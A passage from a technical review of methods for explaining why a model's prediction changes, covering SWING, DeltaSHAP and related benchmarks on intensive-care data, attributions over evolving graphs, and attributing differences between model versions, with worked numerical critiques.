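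The experiment covers one attribution method, one dataset and one network. Kim and colleagues report no similar comparison for other methods that are not linear in the model, such as FIT or the other mask methods in their benchmark. These methods might fail for different reasons, since FIT, for instance, does not fix how many inputs can receive high scores.

The conference slides by Kim and colleagues don't add another subtraction test either. The Chinese-language blog 时空探索之旅 (2026), in *ICLR 2026*, lists the four reviewers' scores as 6, 6, 4 and 6. These probably predate the authors' replies, because ICLR (2026) reset all scores to their earlier state after a leak of reviewers' identities led to threats and pressure to change scores. We can't tell from the scores alone whether any reviewer questioned the Dynamask experiment.

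The main benchmark contains better evidence about subtraction in general. For GradientSHAP, Kim and colleagues subtract two attributions of f with a shared baseline. On the same data and network, the difference has a CPD of 13.73 and a correlation of 0.14, both higher than the adapted mask's 11.72 and 0.04. Integrated Gradients, for which subtraction and the wrapper give the same attributions, scores 13.42 and 0.17. The Dynamask result is therefore good evidence against subtracting masks, but not against subtracting attributions from methods that are linear in the model.

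## Benchmarks of methods that explain the change itself

SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients), which Kim and colleagues designed to explain prediction changes, had the best overall scores in their main benchmark. It replaces the zero baseline and straight-line path of Integrated Gradients with windows from the patient's own record.

### How SWING works

Let x be the earlier window and y the later one, and write x⁻ and y⁻ for the windows that end one time step before each. SWING integrates gradients along four paths:

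- from x⁻ to y and from x⁻ to x;
- from y⁻ to y and from y⁻ to x.

Each path runs through all the recorded windows between its two ends, with a straight line from each window to the next. For hourly data and a gap of 24 hours, the path from x⁻ to y has 25 segments, and the path from y⁻ to x runs backwards in time and has 23. A single straight line between the two ends would pass through mixtures of two records about a day apart, which may not resemble any real patient. By default, the software evaluates gradients at 50 points along each path.

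Write L(a → b) for the list of credits along the path from a to b. SWING then combines the four lists:

½ [L(x⁻ → y) − L(x⁻ → x)] + ½ [L(y⁻ → y) − L(y⁻ → x)]

Each bracket is a difference of attributions against a shared baseline, so Kim and colleagues still subtract attributions, but they use a recent window as the baseline instead of zeros. Each bracket also sums to f(y) − f(x), so SWING is complete.

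### Four paths or one

If we track credit by position in the window, the four paths reduce to one. Credits add up over a path's segments, and reversing a path reverses their signs. The path from x⁻ to y passes through x, so subtracting its first segment leaves L(x → y). In the other bracket, subtracting the backward path from y⁻ to x is the same as adding the forward path from x to y⁻, and adding the last segment, from y⁻ to y, again gives L(x → y). SWING is then a single integral along the recorded history, and it gives no credit to a position whose value never changed. For adjacent predictions, that history is one straight segment, and SWING equals the direct attribution of the change by Integrated Gradients. Using one path would also take about a quarter of the computation.

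But Kim and colleagues index credit by clock time, so the reduction fails. Their formula evaluates each list for a window ending at a particular time. It most naturally means that a position's credit goes to the measurement in that position in the window at the end of the path. The last position then refers to the newest measurement of y in one list and the newest measurement of x in another, so the shared segments no longer cancel measurement by measurement. The published algorithm stores all credits in one grid covering both windows but does not specify how positions map to the grid's rows.

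When the linear model with weight 1 on the older reading and 2 on the newer receives four consecutive readings of 0, 0, 5 and 0, its output falls from 10 to 5 as the window moves from (0, 5) to (5, 0). If attributions are indexed by position, SWING gives (5, −10), like the direct attribution. If they are indexed by clock time, the first bracket gives −5 to the reading of 5 and nothing to the others, while the second gives +5 to the reading of 5 and −10 to the newest reading. Averaging the two brackets gives 0 for the reading of 5 and −5 for the newest reading. Subtraction with a baseline of zeros, also indexed by clock time, instead attributes the whole fall to the reading of 5.

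The clock-time version also depends on how far back the baselines lie, even for this linear model. If the analyst uses x and y as baselines instead of x⁻ and y⁻, the last three readings get 2.5, −2.5 and −5. The version by position gives (5, −10) for any baseline along the recorded history.

One experiment in the benchmark suggests which version the software used. Kim and colleagues varied the distance of the baselines at a gap of 24 steps. The correlation score was 0.11 with x and y as baselines, 0.21 with baselines one step back and 0.17 with baselines ten steps back. If the software assigned credit by position, these scores would differ only by the error of approximating the integrals. That error is unlikely to explain the difference of 0.10 between the first two settings, because they have almost the same number of segments per path. The published scores therefore probably come from a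 version indexed by clock time, which is related but not identical to direct attribution.

### Fifteen methods on intensive care data

The main comparison uses the same MIMIC-III task, network and removal procedure as the Dynamask test, and again covers adjacent predictions. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the counterpart of CPD for the 50 lowest-ranked readings, so a good method has a high CPD and a low CPP. The table gives both scores multiplied by 1,000.

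| Method | How it ranks readings | CPD | CPP | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | Gradients through recorded windows | 23.87 | 17.76 | 0.40 |
| WinIT | Effects on several later predictions | 19.64 | 29.22 | 0.21 |
| TimeX | A second model trained to explain the first | 16.99 | 50.34 | 0.03 |
| Extrmask | A learned mask with learned replacement values | 16.66 | 29.91 | 0.08 |
| TIMING | Integrated Gradients with random segments held fixed | 14.99 | 31.22 | 0.19 |
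| GradientSHAP | Gradients from random baselines | 13.73 | 32.97 | 0.14 |
| DeepLIFT | Changes passed back through the network | 13.58 | 35.96 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients from a baseline of zeros | 13.42 | 33.55 | 0.17 |
| Augmented occlusion | Replacement with values from training data | 13.24 | 36.13 | 0.28 |
| Occlusion | Replacement with zeros or noise | 13.14 | 44.02 | 0.26 |
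| ContraLSP | A sparse mask learned by contrasting examples | 12.88 | 41.62 | 0.03 |
| Dynamask | A learned mask | 11.72 | 53.07 | 0.04 |
| TimeX++ | A revised version of TimeX | 11.12 | 34.21 | 0.03 |
| FIT | Shifts in the predicted distribution | 3.40 | 35.52 | 0.06 |
| LIME | A weighted linear model fitted nearby | 2.26 | 32.46 | 0.02 |

SWING leads on all three scores, and it is the only method whose top 50 readings matter more than its bottom 50. Nine methods have a CPD between 11 and 15, so this score hardly separates recent mask methods from simple occlusion. The correlation separates them better, since the two forms of occlusion reach 0.26 and 0.28, while no method that learns a mask or a second model exceeds 0.08.

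SWING also scored highest when the predictions differed by at least 10 percentage points, with a CPD of 397.28 against 281.32 for Integrated Gradients and a correlation of 0.57 against 0.37. Its relative advantage in CPD was 41%, compared with 86% for the smaller changes. SWING also had the highest CPD with two other networks, a convolutional network (44.02 against 29.80 for TIMING) and a Transformer (25.50 against 22.53).

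The two earlier methods closest to the problem are FIT (Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2020) and its extension WinIT (Leung and colleagues, 2021). As Kim and colleagues describe them in DeltaSHAP, FIT measures how much an observation shifts the predicted distribution from one time point to the next. It compares the observation with hypothetical values that a generative model supplies for the data treated as unobserved. WinIT adds up an observation's effects on several later predictions, so it can detect delayed effects. Neither method shows whether a reading raised or lowered the risk.

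### Other datasets

Kim and colleagues report a CPD of 3.10 for SWING, 2.73 for TIMING and 2.68 for Integrated Gradients on PhysioNet 2019, a sepsis task with records from several hospital systems. WinIT, the runner-up on MIMIC-III, scored 1.86. SWING's correlation was 0.32, twice that of the next-highest method, DeepLIFT.

The Activity dataset contains movement recordings of five people, and the model classifies what they are doing, such as walking, sitting or falling. SWING's CPD of 21.77 was within the margin of error of DeepLIFT's 21.01, but its correlation was higher, 0.46 against 0.17. The model was trained on recordings of three people and validated on those of a fourth, so all these scores come from the fifth person.

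The researchers know what determines the labels in two synthetic datasets. In Delayed Spike, the label switches to 1 two steps after a spike in one of three variables. WinIT had the highest CPD, 426.69 against 317.95 for SWING, but the 50 readings it ranked lowest moved the output almost as much as the 50 it ranked highest, and its correlation was −0.02. DeepLIFT had the best correlation, 0.58, ahead of Integrated Gradients with 0.46 and SWING with 0.44. In Switch-Feature, a hidden state determines which of three variables matters, and SWING's CPD of 536.43 was almost the same as augmented occlusion's 533.94.

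Removing 50 readings is much harsher here, because a Delayed Spike window has only 120. Kim and colleagues also report only removal scores for these datasets. They could have tested the explanations without removing any readings by checking how often each method ranked the spike first.

### Subtraction in the same table

Provided that its baseline is fixed, the Integrated Gradients row also scores plain subtraction, although Kim and colleagues do not label it that way.

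The ablation study confirms this with the actual software. In one variant, Kim and colleagues removed both the recent baselines and the paths through recorded windows, which left Integrated Gradients applied to each prediction along a straight line from zeros, with the two sets of attributions subtracted. At a gap of 24 steps, this variant had a CPD of 45.82 and a CPP of 104.05, compared with 45.75 and 103.48 for Integrated Gradients through the wrapper. The differences are within the standard errors, and the correlation is 0.20 for both.

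For adjacent predictions, the main table thus compares subtracting attributions computed with a zero baseline (CPD 13.42, correlation 0.17) with subtracting attributions computed with recent windows as the baseline (23.87 and 0.40). If credit were assigned by window position, the SWING row would be the direct attribution of the change, and the table would compare the two procedures exactly. Because credit is indexed by clock time, the comparison is looser, but it still supports measuring change from the patient's recent state instead of from zeros. It does not support the claim that subtracting attributions is invalid, because the better-scoring method also subtracts them.

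### Longer gaps

The ranking changes when the two predictions are further apart. At six steps, WinIT (52.98), TIMING (52.76) and SWING (51.46) had similar CPDs. At 24 steps, SWING fell behind both TIMING and plain subtraction:

| Procedure at a gap of 24 steps | CPD | CPP | Correlation | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 58.83 | 97.93 | 0.22 | No |
| SWING with two paths | 55.01 | 71.01 | 0.19 | No |
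| Integrated Gradients | 45.75 | 103.48 | 0.20 | Yes |
| SWING | 41.07 | 60.29 | 0.21 | Yes |

SWING kept a large lead on CPP, so the readings it ranks lowest have little effect by this test. But it was no longer the best at finding the readings with the largest effects, and it had lost its advantage in correlation. A doctor comparing this morning's readings with yesterday morning's would face a gap of this length.

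*TIMING* makes two objections to Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. All readings grow in proportion along the straight line, so the method never tests what happens when the pattern over time is disrupted. The scaled-down records may also be unlike anything in the training data. TIMING therefore holds randomly chosen segments at their actual values while the other readings grow from zero. A reading's credit is averaged over the random choices in which it grew. To save time, the software makes a new random choice at each point of the integration instead of repeating the whole integration for each choice.

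TIMING scored slightly higher than Integrated Gradients in the paper's preliminary test on predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, with a CPD of 0.366 ± 0.021 compared with 0.342 ± 0.021. Both scored well above three recent mask and surrogate methods, the best of which reached 0.204.

TIMING's credits do not generally add up to the output. An example is the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with each feature having an even chance of being held fixed. When x₁ grows from zero, its credit is ½ if x₂ grows with it and 1 if x₂ stays at 1, so its average credit is ¾. The same holds for x₂, so the credits sum to 1.5 for an output of 1.

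The other incomplete procedure in the table is SWING with only the paths from x⁻ to x and from y⁻ to y. These paths start from different windows, whose outputs don't cancel, so the credits sum to the latest hour's change minus the change in the hour before the earlier prediction. If a patient's risk rose from 10% to 12% in that earlier hour and from 30% to 31% in the latest hour, a day later, the credits sum to 1 − 2 = −1 point, although the risk rose by 19 points between the two predictions, from 12% to 31%. Yet this variant has a higher CPD than the complete version. Kim and colleagues accept the complete version's lower CPD in exchange for better CPP and correlation.

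CPD cannot detect the missing 20 points because it uses only the order of the readings. Kim and colleagues also take absolute values before scoring, so multiplying every attribution by ten or reversing every sign would leave all three scores unchanged. A high CPD shows that a method found influential readings, but not that it correctly described how much each one raised or lowered the risk.

### DeltaSHAP: only the newest measurements

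To let a monitor explain each new prediction quickly, Kim and colleagues limited DeltaSHAP to explaining the difference that the newest measurements make to the output. The method calculates an LSTM's output without those measurements by filling each missing value with the last known one. It then uses Shapley values, estimated from 25 random orders, to divide the difference among the newest measurements. Variables not measured at the latest time step receive no credit.

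In the linear example, this difference is twice the change that a nurse sees on the monitor. The window moves from (0, 5) to (5, 0), and the output falls by 5. DeltaSHAP compares the output at (5, 0), which is 5, with the output at (5, 5), which is 15, so it attributes −10 to the newest reading. The remaining +5 is the effect of moving the window forward with the last value repeated.

If no new measurement arrives, the difference that DeltaSHAP explains is zero, even though the output may change. In the same example without the last reading, the window becomes (5, 5) and the output rises from 10 to 15. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss delayed effects of earlier observations. It is better suited to explaining how the latest results affected the risk than why the risk differs from an hour ago.

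DeltaSHAP's evaluation removed a quarter of the newest measurements, starting with the highest-ranked. On MIMIC-III, DeltaSHAP's AUPD was 22.59, 62% higher than the 13.95 of DeepLIFT, the next best method. These scores are not comparable with those of the later benchmark, which removes readings from the whole record. The choice of which readings to remove also affects how the other methods rank. FIT scored 12.60 and WinIT 10.06 here, but WinIT was far ahead when the software removed readings from all time steps.

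Kim and colleagues also recorded how much the removals changed the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients who will deteriorate above those who will not. FIT scored 408 and Integrated Gradients 404, both ahead of DeltaSHAP at 395.

DeltaSHAP's claimed speed advantage is less certain. In the main comparison, it took 0.02 seconds per patient window, 33% less than the 0.03 seconds taken by the fastest alternatives. But the ablation study lists 0.05 seconds for the same default settings, which would make DeltaSHAP slower than DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients.

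Averaging over many orders also made little difference. A single random order gave an AUPD of 22.14, and 100 orders gave 22.61. The newest measurements may hardly interact in this network, or the score may be insensitive to how a method divides their interactions. In either case, the Shapley value's treatment of interactions does not explain DeltaSHAP's lead.

### Whether the removal test favours recent baselines

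The same ablation study suggests a more likely reason for DeltaSHAP's lead, which is that it measures almost exactly the intervention that the removal test applies. DeltaSHAP fills missing values with the last known values, and the test overwrites readings in the same way. When Kim and colleagues filled the missing values with zeros instead, DeltaSHAP's AUPD fell from 22.58 to 8.49, below the 13.46 of Integrated Gradients.

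SWING has a similar advantage. For adjacent predictions, the recorded path moves each position in the window through consecutive values of the same variable. If a reading equals the two before it, its credit is exactly zero, whether the software indexes by position or by clock time. Forward-filling that reading also has no effect, so the test will always score SWING as correct on it. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros could give a steady heart rate of 130 a large credit. The test would count this as an error, although it only compares the heart rate with its value an hour ago and doesn't measure whether a rate of 130 changes the risk compared with a normal rate.

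If this argument is right, the CPP should be even lower than the 17.76 reported for SWING, which is the lowest in the table. Height and weight are among the model's inputs, and over two adjacent 48-hour windows they supply 98 readings that rarely change. The 50 lowest-ranked readings should therefore all be harmless to remove, giving a CPP near zero. The software may treat some readings differently, such as those at the start of the record, which have no earlier value to copy.

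Replacing removed readings with zeros would also favour some methods, those with a baseline of zeros. A better check would be to rank all the methods under several removal rules and see whether the order holds. Kim and colleagues compared the rules only for SWING, whose CPD was 28.12 with zeros, 14.85 with averages and 12.98 with forward-filling. They do not explain why the last figure differs from the 23.87 in their main table, although both come from MIMIC-III with an LSTM and forward-filling.

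A recent baseline is still a sensible choice for explaining a change, since the user wants to know what happened since the last prediction. But the scores are weak evidence for that choice because the baseline matches the removal test. They largely measure how well each method predicts the effect of reverting a reading to its previous value.

### Networks whose graph changes

The same problem arises when the connections between data points change, rather than the data. A graph neural network makes predictions about nodes, such as papers in a citation network or reviews on a website. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with messages from its neighbours. A new connection can therefore change the prediction for a node several steps away, and an analyst may want to know which messages caused the change.

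Liu, Zhang and Xie (2022), in *Explaining GNN over Evolving Graphs using Information Flow*, attribute the change in a prediction to paths through the network's computation. In a network with two layers, a path is a sequence of three nodes, such as L to K to J. If a new edge connects K and J, this path carries a new message from L to J. Paths that do not use the new edge receive no credit.

Liu and colleagues attribute the change directly by adapting DeepLIFT, with the old graph as the reference. To calculate the credits, their method multiplies DeepLIFT's ratios along each path. It works on logits, the class scores that the network converts into probabilities, and the credits for each class sum to the change in that class's logit. In a test with randomly chosen network weights, the sum matched the actual change to within 0.00001 for every affected node.

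To see why the reference matters, suppose a unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. In the old graph it receives a message of 1, so it outputs 1. A new edge adds a message of −3, so the total becomes −2 and the output falls to 0. With the old graph as the reference, the input changes by −3 and the output by −1, a ratio of ⅓. The new path's attribution is −3 × ⅓ = −1, and the old path's is 0.

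GNN-LRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for graphs, instead explains a prediction by passing its value back along the paths of a single graph. Liu and colleagues prove that its basic form is a special case of their method, with an edgeless graph as the reference. In the example, GNN-LRP assigns 1 to the old path before the change. Afterwards the output is zero, so both paths get zero. Subtracting the two attributions gives −1 to the old path and nothing to the new edge that caused the fall. The total is correct, but it is assigned to the wrong part of the graph, as can happen when attributions are subtracted with an unsuitable baseline.

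### Choosing a few paths

A well-connected node can have more than 1,000 altered paths, too many to read. Listing only those with the largest credits can mislead, because large credits of opposite sign may cancel. Liu and colleagues give the example of a logit that rises by 2, with path credits of −9, 10 and 1. The credit of 10 alone overstates the change by 8, and 10 and 1 together overstate it by 9. The credit of 1 alone is as close to the true change as the sum of −9 and 10, and it needs only one path instead of two.

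Their method, AxiomPath-Convex, therefore chooses the paths jointly. It gives each path a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to the number of paths allowed in the explanation. It adds the weighted credits to the old logits, converts the result into probabilities, and compares these with the new prediction using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An optimiser finds the weights that minimise this divergence, and the paths with the highest weights form the explanation.

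The problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The solution is not always unique, although Liu and colleagues state that it is. If two paths have identical credits, moving weight from one to the other leaves the fit unchanged, so two equally good explanations could include different paths.

An analyst who compares only the probabilities of the most likely classes can miss a change that the divergence captures. Suppose the probabilities of three classes go from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The highest probability is 0.5 both times, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two is zero, as if nothing had changed. The divergence compares each class's probability before and after, and is about 0.10.

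### Results on changing graphs

The 2022 experiments used seven datasets: three citation networks, two networks of products that Amazon customers bought together, and two networks of co-authors. The researchers added 200 random edges to each and explained the nodes whose predicted class changed. To score an explanation, they removed the selected paths from the new computation and measured how far the resulting prediction was from the old one. The score is 1 if removing the paths has no effect and 0 if it restores the old prediction.

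AxiomPath-Convex had the best (lowest) average score on every dataset and for every number of selected paths. DeepLIFT came second, clearly behind on four datasets and closer on the other three. The version of DeepLIFT tested ranked paths by the difference between their contributions to the new and the old predicted class. GNN-LRP's scores were erratic and sometimes got worse as it selected more paths.

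These results are stronger evidence about how to choose paths than about how to attribute the change. One variant used the same credits as AxiomPath-Convex but chose the paths whose credits had the largest sums over all classes, and it did worse than DeepLIFT. That sum is a poor way to rank paths, because a path that raises every logit by 10 has a very large sum but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The experiment therefore does not show how well the direct attributions would do with a better simple ranking.

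The follow-up by Liu, Zhang and Xie (2024), *A Differential Geometric View and Explainability of GNN on Evolving Graphs*, covers removed edges as well as added ones, and mostly uses real changes. The data include reviews on Yelp, rumours on Twitter and Weibo, trust between Bitcoin traders and messages between students. For a set of molecules, the researchers added or removed five edges at random. The tasks were to classify nodes, predict links and classify whole graphs.

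This time they tested explanations in both directions. Removing the selected paths from the new graph should bring the prediction back to the old one, and adding them to the old graph should produce the new one. AxiomPath-Convex again had the lowest average divergence. Its lead was clear on YelpChi and in most settings on Weibo, but in some other settings it was only slightly better than the next method or about equal to it. It did less well when the old or new prediction was close to 100% for one class, because a few paths were then rarely enough to reproduce the change.

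One competing method in the 2024 study was a difference of attributions. It summed the gradients of each path's edges on the old graph and on the new graph, then subtracted one sum from the other. Liu and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to find the important paths. But gradients are not complete attributions, so subtracting them can fail even without interactions. Liu and colleagues did not test subtraction with a complete method, since they applied GNN-LRP only to the new graph.

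Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest subtracting GNN-LRP scores as a faster substitute for their own attributions. An analyst could still apply the optimiser to the subtracted scores, but this can fail, as the example with the messages of 1 and −3 shows. Subtraction gives zero credit to the only altered path in that example. Because the optimiser selects only among altered paths, no choice of weights could explain the fall.

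## Studies of updated models: same input, different model

A prediction can also change because someone replaced the model. Suppose a hospital retrains its sepsis monitor, and the new model predicts a 45% risk from the same patient record for which the old one predicted 30% yesterday. No measurement has changed, so a direct attribution that uses the earlier input as the baseline would assign zero to every measurement. The hospital can still ask how differently the two models use each measurement.

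### The difference of two models is a model

Let f₁ be the old model and f₂ the new one. Their difference, f₂ − f₁, takes the same inputs as either model and returns one number, so it is a model too. For any method that is linear in the model,

A(f₂ − f₁, x; b) = A(f₂, x; b) − A(f₁, x; b)

Subtracting one model's attributions from the other's therefore gives exactly the attribution of the difference between their outputs, however nonlinear the models are. If the patient's record had also changed, the change in prediction would have to be divided between the measurements and the model. Budhathoki and colleagues do this by treating the model as one more cause.

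The total needs more care than before. With a complete method, the subtracted attributions sum to

[f₂(x) − f₁(x)] − [f₂(b) − f₁(b)]

When the model stays fixed, the baseline's output cancels, but two models can give different outputs for the baseline. If the baseline patient's risk is 5% under the old model and 8% under the new one, the attributions sum to 25 and 37 points. Their difference explains 12 of the 15 points by which the prediction rose, and the other 3 are the rise in the baseline patient's risk. An analyst should report those 3 points separately, because they are not attributed to any measurement.

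### What still breaks the subtraction

Many Shapley methods use a background dataset instead of a single baseline. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that even in a linear model, a feature's attribution then depends on the background mean. If the coefficient is 2, the feature's value is 5 and the mean moves from 3 to 4, the attribution falls from 4 to 2 although the model is the same.

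It is easy to make the mistake of using a different background for each model, because analysts commonly use the training data as the background, and a retrained model has new training data. *RelShap* (2026) considers the choice of reference data negligible as long as the distributions stay aligned, but models are often retrained because the data has shifted. *Do not explain without context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) gives examples in which small changes to the reference data reverse an explanation's conclusion. Using one background for both models avoids the problem, though the attributions still depend on which background is chosen, as *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) demonstrates.

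As with a single model, the explained class must stay the same. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) scores both models on the class that the new model predicts. Normalised maps remain unsuitable because they would completely hide an update that doubled every output.

Some features may exist in only one model. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley assign zero to a feature that a model ignores, so an analyst can combine the two feature lists and subtract. But if the old monitor reads temperature in Celsius and the new one reads it in Fahrenheit, subtraction moves attribution from the Celsius feature to the Fahrenheit feature, even though the models' predictions may agree for every patient. If two language models split text into different tokens, their feature lists may not match at all.

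### Delta-Audit: 45 small updates

Hemmat and Fatemi tested subtraction on small classifiers, using three standard datasets: Breast Cancer (569 cases, 30 features), Wine (178 cases, 13 features) and Digits (1,797 images of 64 pixels). For each of five types of model they made three pairs, such as a random forest with unlimited depth and one with at most five levels, which gave 45 comparisons across the three datasets.

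Their attribution method is occlusion. The baseline, which both models share, is each feature's training average, and the results are sometimes averaged with those for the median. Two of their measures compare the attribution shift with the change in output:

- the Delta Conservation Error (DCE) is the average absolute difference between the sum of the subtracted attributions and the change in output;
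- the Behaviour-Attribution Coupling (BAC) is the correlation, across test cases, between the total size of the attribution shift and the size of the output change.

| Model type | Average attribution shift | DCE | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36.23 | 29.61 | 0.81 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.36 | 17.97 | 0.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.30 | 5.00 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
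| Support vector machine | 2.19 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

Hemmat and Fatemi note that the attributions do not generally sum to the output change, because occlusion is not additive. For example, suppose the update adds the term x₁x₂ and both features are 1. With a zero baseline, removing either feature removes the whole term, so occlusion credits 1 to each feature even though the output rose by only 1.

Error can also come from the two models' different outputs at the baseline. The score of a logistic regression is linear, so occlusion is complete for it, and its DCE of 0.53 can come only from this baseline gap. Hemmat and Fatemi recommend switching to Integrated Gradients when the DCE is high, which would remove the error from interactions but leave the baseline gap.

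The scale of the scores probably inflates the largest shifts. For models that return probabilities, the score is the log-odds, with 10⁻⁹ added to keep it finite. The score is about 20.7 when all five nearest neighbours have the same label, but 2.2 when nine out of ten do. Going from five neighbours to ten can therefore move the score by 18.5 if just one of the added neighbours has a different label, which may be why this update produced some of the largest shifts in the study.

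Five pairs had a DCE of exactly zero, which Hemmat and Fatemi present as a successful check on small changes. But the two models in each pair appear to be identical, so any deterministic attribution method would pass. Three pairs differ only in how the software searches for the same nearest neighbours. The two Wine forests consider either the square root or the base-2 logarithm of 13 features at each split, and both round down to 3. The remaining pair uses two options for a support vector machine setting that give the same value on standardised data.

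The highest couplings may not reflect a meaningful change, because correlation ignores size. BAC reached 0.998 for a change of kernel on Breast Cancer, but it also reached 0.956 on Wine for the same support vector setting, where any difference should be rounding error.

The Delta-Audit documentation page *Δ-Attribution Concepts* interprets a high BAC with a low DCE as a well-explained update. However, both measures stay the same if we shuffle the attribution differences among the features. They can therefore show that the attributions changed when the output did, but not that they identify the right features.

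### What caused the shift

Kim and colleagues object to subtraction on mathematical grounds. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, about causes, in *Position*, now titled *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. They consider checkpoints, which are successive versions of a language model, and interventions such as fine-tuning that turn one into the next. A difference between two explanations can show that the new checkpoint relies more on some word, but not whether the content of the training data caused this or whether any further training would have done the same.

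The paper sets out ten requirements for explaining such a shift. Four bear directly on subtraction:

- aligned measurement: the analyst explains both checkpoints with the same prompts, target outputs and settings;
- contrastive relevance: a difference counts only if it goes with the change in behaviour, and not if it also appears where behaviour stayed the same;
- specificity: a placebo, meaning a comparable intervention without the suspected ingredient, does not produce the same difference;
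- causal verifiability: manipulating the suspected factor changes the behaviour.

Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate these with a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned it on harmful medical advice and gave it 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms. The share of answers that recommended urgent care, counted by keywords, fell from 29.0% in the original model to 10.8%. They also fine-tuned a placebo model in the same way on correct medical advice. It scored 36.6%, which was not significantly different from the original, so the harmful content mattered and not just the extra training.

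They then applied Integrated Gradients to both checkpoints and subtracted the attributions. For an example prompt, "headache" had the largest attribution in the fine-tuned model, but "mild" had gained the most, and it ranked first by gain in three separate fine-tuning runs. An explanation of the new model alone would not have shown this gain or what the update suppressed. In a related analysis of internal features, eight of the 20 most changed features had become less active, and none of these eight was among the 20 most active in the new model.

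The result for "mild" does not meet all the paper's own requirements. Ciaperoni and colleagues call it primarily correlational, and they report no attributions for the placebo model, so "mild" might have gained just as much from training on correct advice. The check would take one more subtraction. With a method that is linear in the model, subtracting the placebo's shift from the harmful model's shift cancels the original model:

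[A(harmful) − A(original)] − [A(placebo) − A(original)] = A(harmful) − A(placebo)

It is also unclear whether they scored both checkpoints on the same response. If they scored each checkpoint on its own response, the subtraction compares attributions for different outputs, as it does when the predicted class changes.

For causal evidence they used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one model into another while it runs. Copying the original model's activations into the third-to-last layer of the harmful model raised its urgent-care rate from 10.8% to 22.6%. The reverse patch lowered the original's rate from 29.0% to 10.8%, and a patch at an early layer did not help. This is good evidence that the difference passes through the late layer, but weaker evidence that it arises there. As the paper notes, patching the very last layer would trivially reproduce the other model's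 output, and the chosen layer is only two layers earlier. The patch also lowered the placebo model's rate from 36.6% to 28.0%, close to the original's. That change was not significant, but it would be expected if the patch pulls any fine-tuned model back towards the original.

A second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, shows why the placebo matters. Ciaperoni and colleagues added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each urgent prompt. The original model then recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the harmful model's rate rose only from 2.2% to 3.2%. A placebo model trained on creative writing did not respond significantly either, so comparing the harmful model with the original alone could not establish that the harmful advice had made it insensitive to the warning. The difference between the two fine-tuned models' responses was −3.2 points, with a 95% confidence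 interval from −12.9 to 7.5, which is too wide to rule out a specific effect of the medical training.

Another of the paper's experiments has the problem with normalised maps. It compares answers from Steerling-8B, a language model that divides its output among named concepts, with and without a few overconfident examples in the prompt. Because the researchers subtracted normalised contributions, a concept's contribution could appear to decline only because others grew.

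Ciaperoni and colleagues answer three objections to their programme. They argue that testing behaviour is not enough, because tests show what changed and when but cannot be used to predict the next shift or guide a targeted repair. They also argue that existing single-model explanations are not enough, because without the old model nobody can tell which patterns are new. Researchers already compare checkpoints, but Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that comparisons without shared standards can give plausible but incompatible results.

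Despite its title, the paper uses subtraction. It calls comparing separate explanations the "simplest instantiation" of its own approach, and its model report for auditors includes the subtracted attributions, labelled as correlational. Its objection would apply equally to a perfect attribution of f₂ − f₁, which describes how the two functions differ but not how the second came about.

### Modelling the disagreement directly

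An analyst can train a third model to predict where two models disagree, instead of explaining each one and comparing the explanations. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) does this with DeltaXplainer. The method labels each training record 1 if the two classifiers give different answers and 0 if they agree, fits a decision tree to these labels, and turns each branch that predicts disagreement into a rule.

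In a synthetic loan example, one rule covers the 2% of records with a salary above about 170,825, an education level above 9.17 and an age of at most 129.6. The age limit is odd because the researchers simulated a population change by shifting the applicants' ages, salaries and education levels.

How well the rules work depends on the kind of change. Rida and colleagues tested them on electricity-market data, requiring each rule to cover at least 1% of the records. After an abrupt shift, an average of seven or eight rules captured 82% of the disagreements. When they shuffled feature values instead, about 30 rules captured only 51%. When they added slight noise, two rules captured 25%, although the tree's accuracy was still 95% because disagreements were rare.

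*Learning-From-Disagreement* (2022) also trains a model on cases where two classifiers disagree, then explains that model with SHAP. The model uses a shared set of features that the analyst designs, because the classifiers' own features may be unavailable.

Rules of this kind show whose decisions flipped, which subtracting attributions for one person cannot do. But they miss updates that don't change any decisions. If two loan models approve the same applicants, but one relies on salary and the other on education, DeltaXplainer has no disagreement to learn from, while subtraction would show the shift. The label 1 also omits the direction and size of the flip.

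Researchers have begun to model the internal differences between versions of a language model. *Delta-Crosscoder* learns a shared dictionary of internal directions for a base model and its fine-tuned version, favouring directions that changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds attribution graphs of what reasoning training added, and includes the base model's computation only as a means by which the additions interact.

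### Permutation importance before and after an update

Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature across a whole dataset. The analyst shuffles the feature's values among the cases and records how much the error rises. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance*, apply this to models that keep learning from a stream of data. When accuracy changes markedly, their software collects a new batch of data, calculates each feature's importance for the current model, and subtracts that feature's importance for the last model explained. It reports the result only if the two models' predictions differ often enough.

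In the simplest test, an object at first belongs to the class if it is small and red, and later if it is medium or large. For a nearest-neighbour model, the importance of size rose from 0.149 to 0.439 and that of colour fell from 0.148 to zero. These figures are close to those the rules imply, which are 4/27 for both features before the change, then 4/9 for size and zero for colour.

The rise in the importance of size does not show that its effect reversed. If the rule had changed from "small" to "not small", every prediction would have flipped, but the importance of size would have been 4/9 both times, so the difference would have been zero. The separate measure of how often predictions differ would detect this change but not identify the feature.

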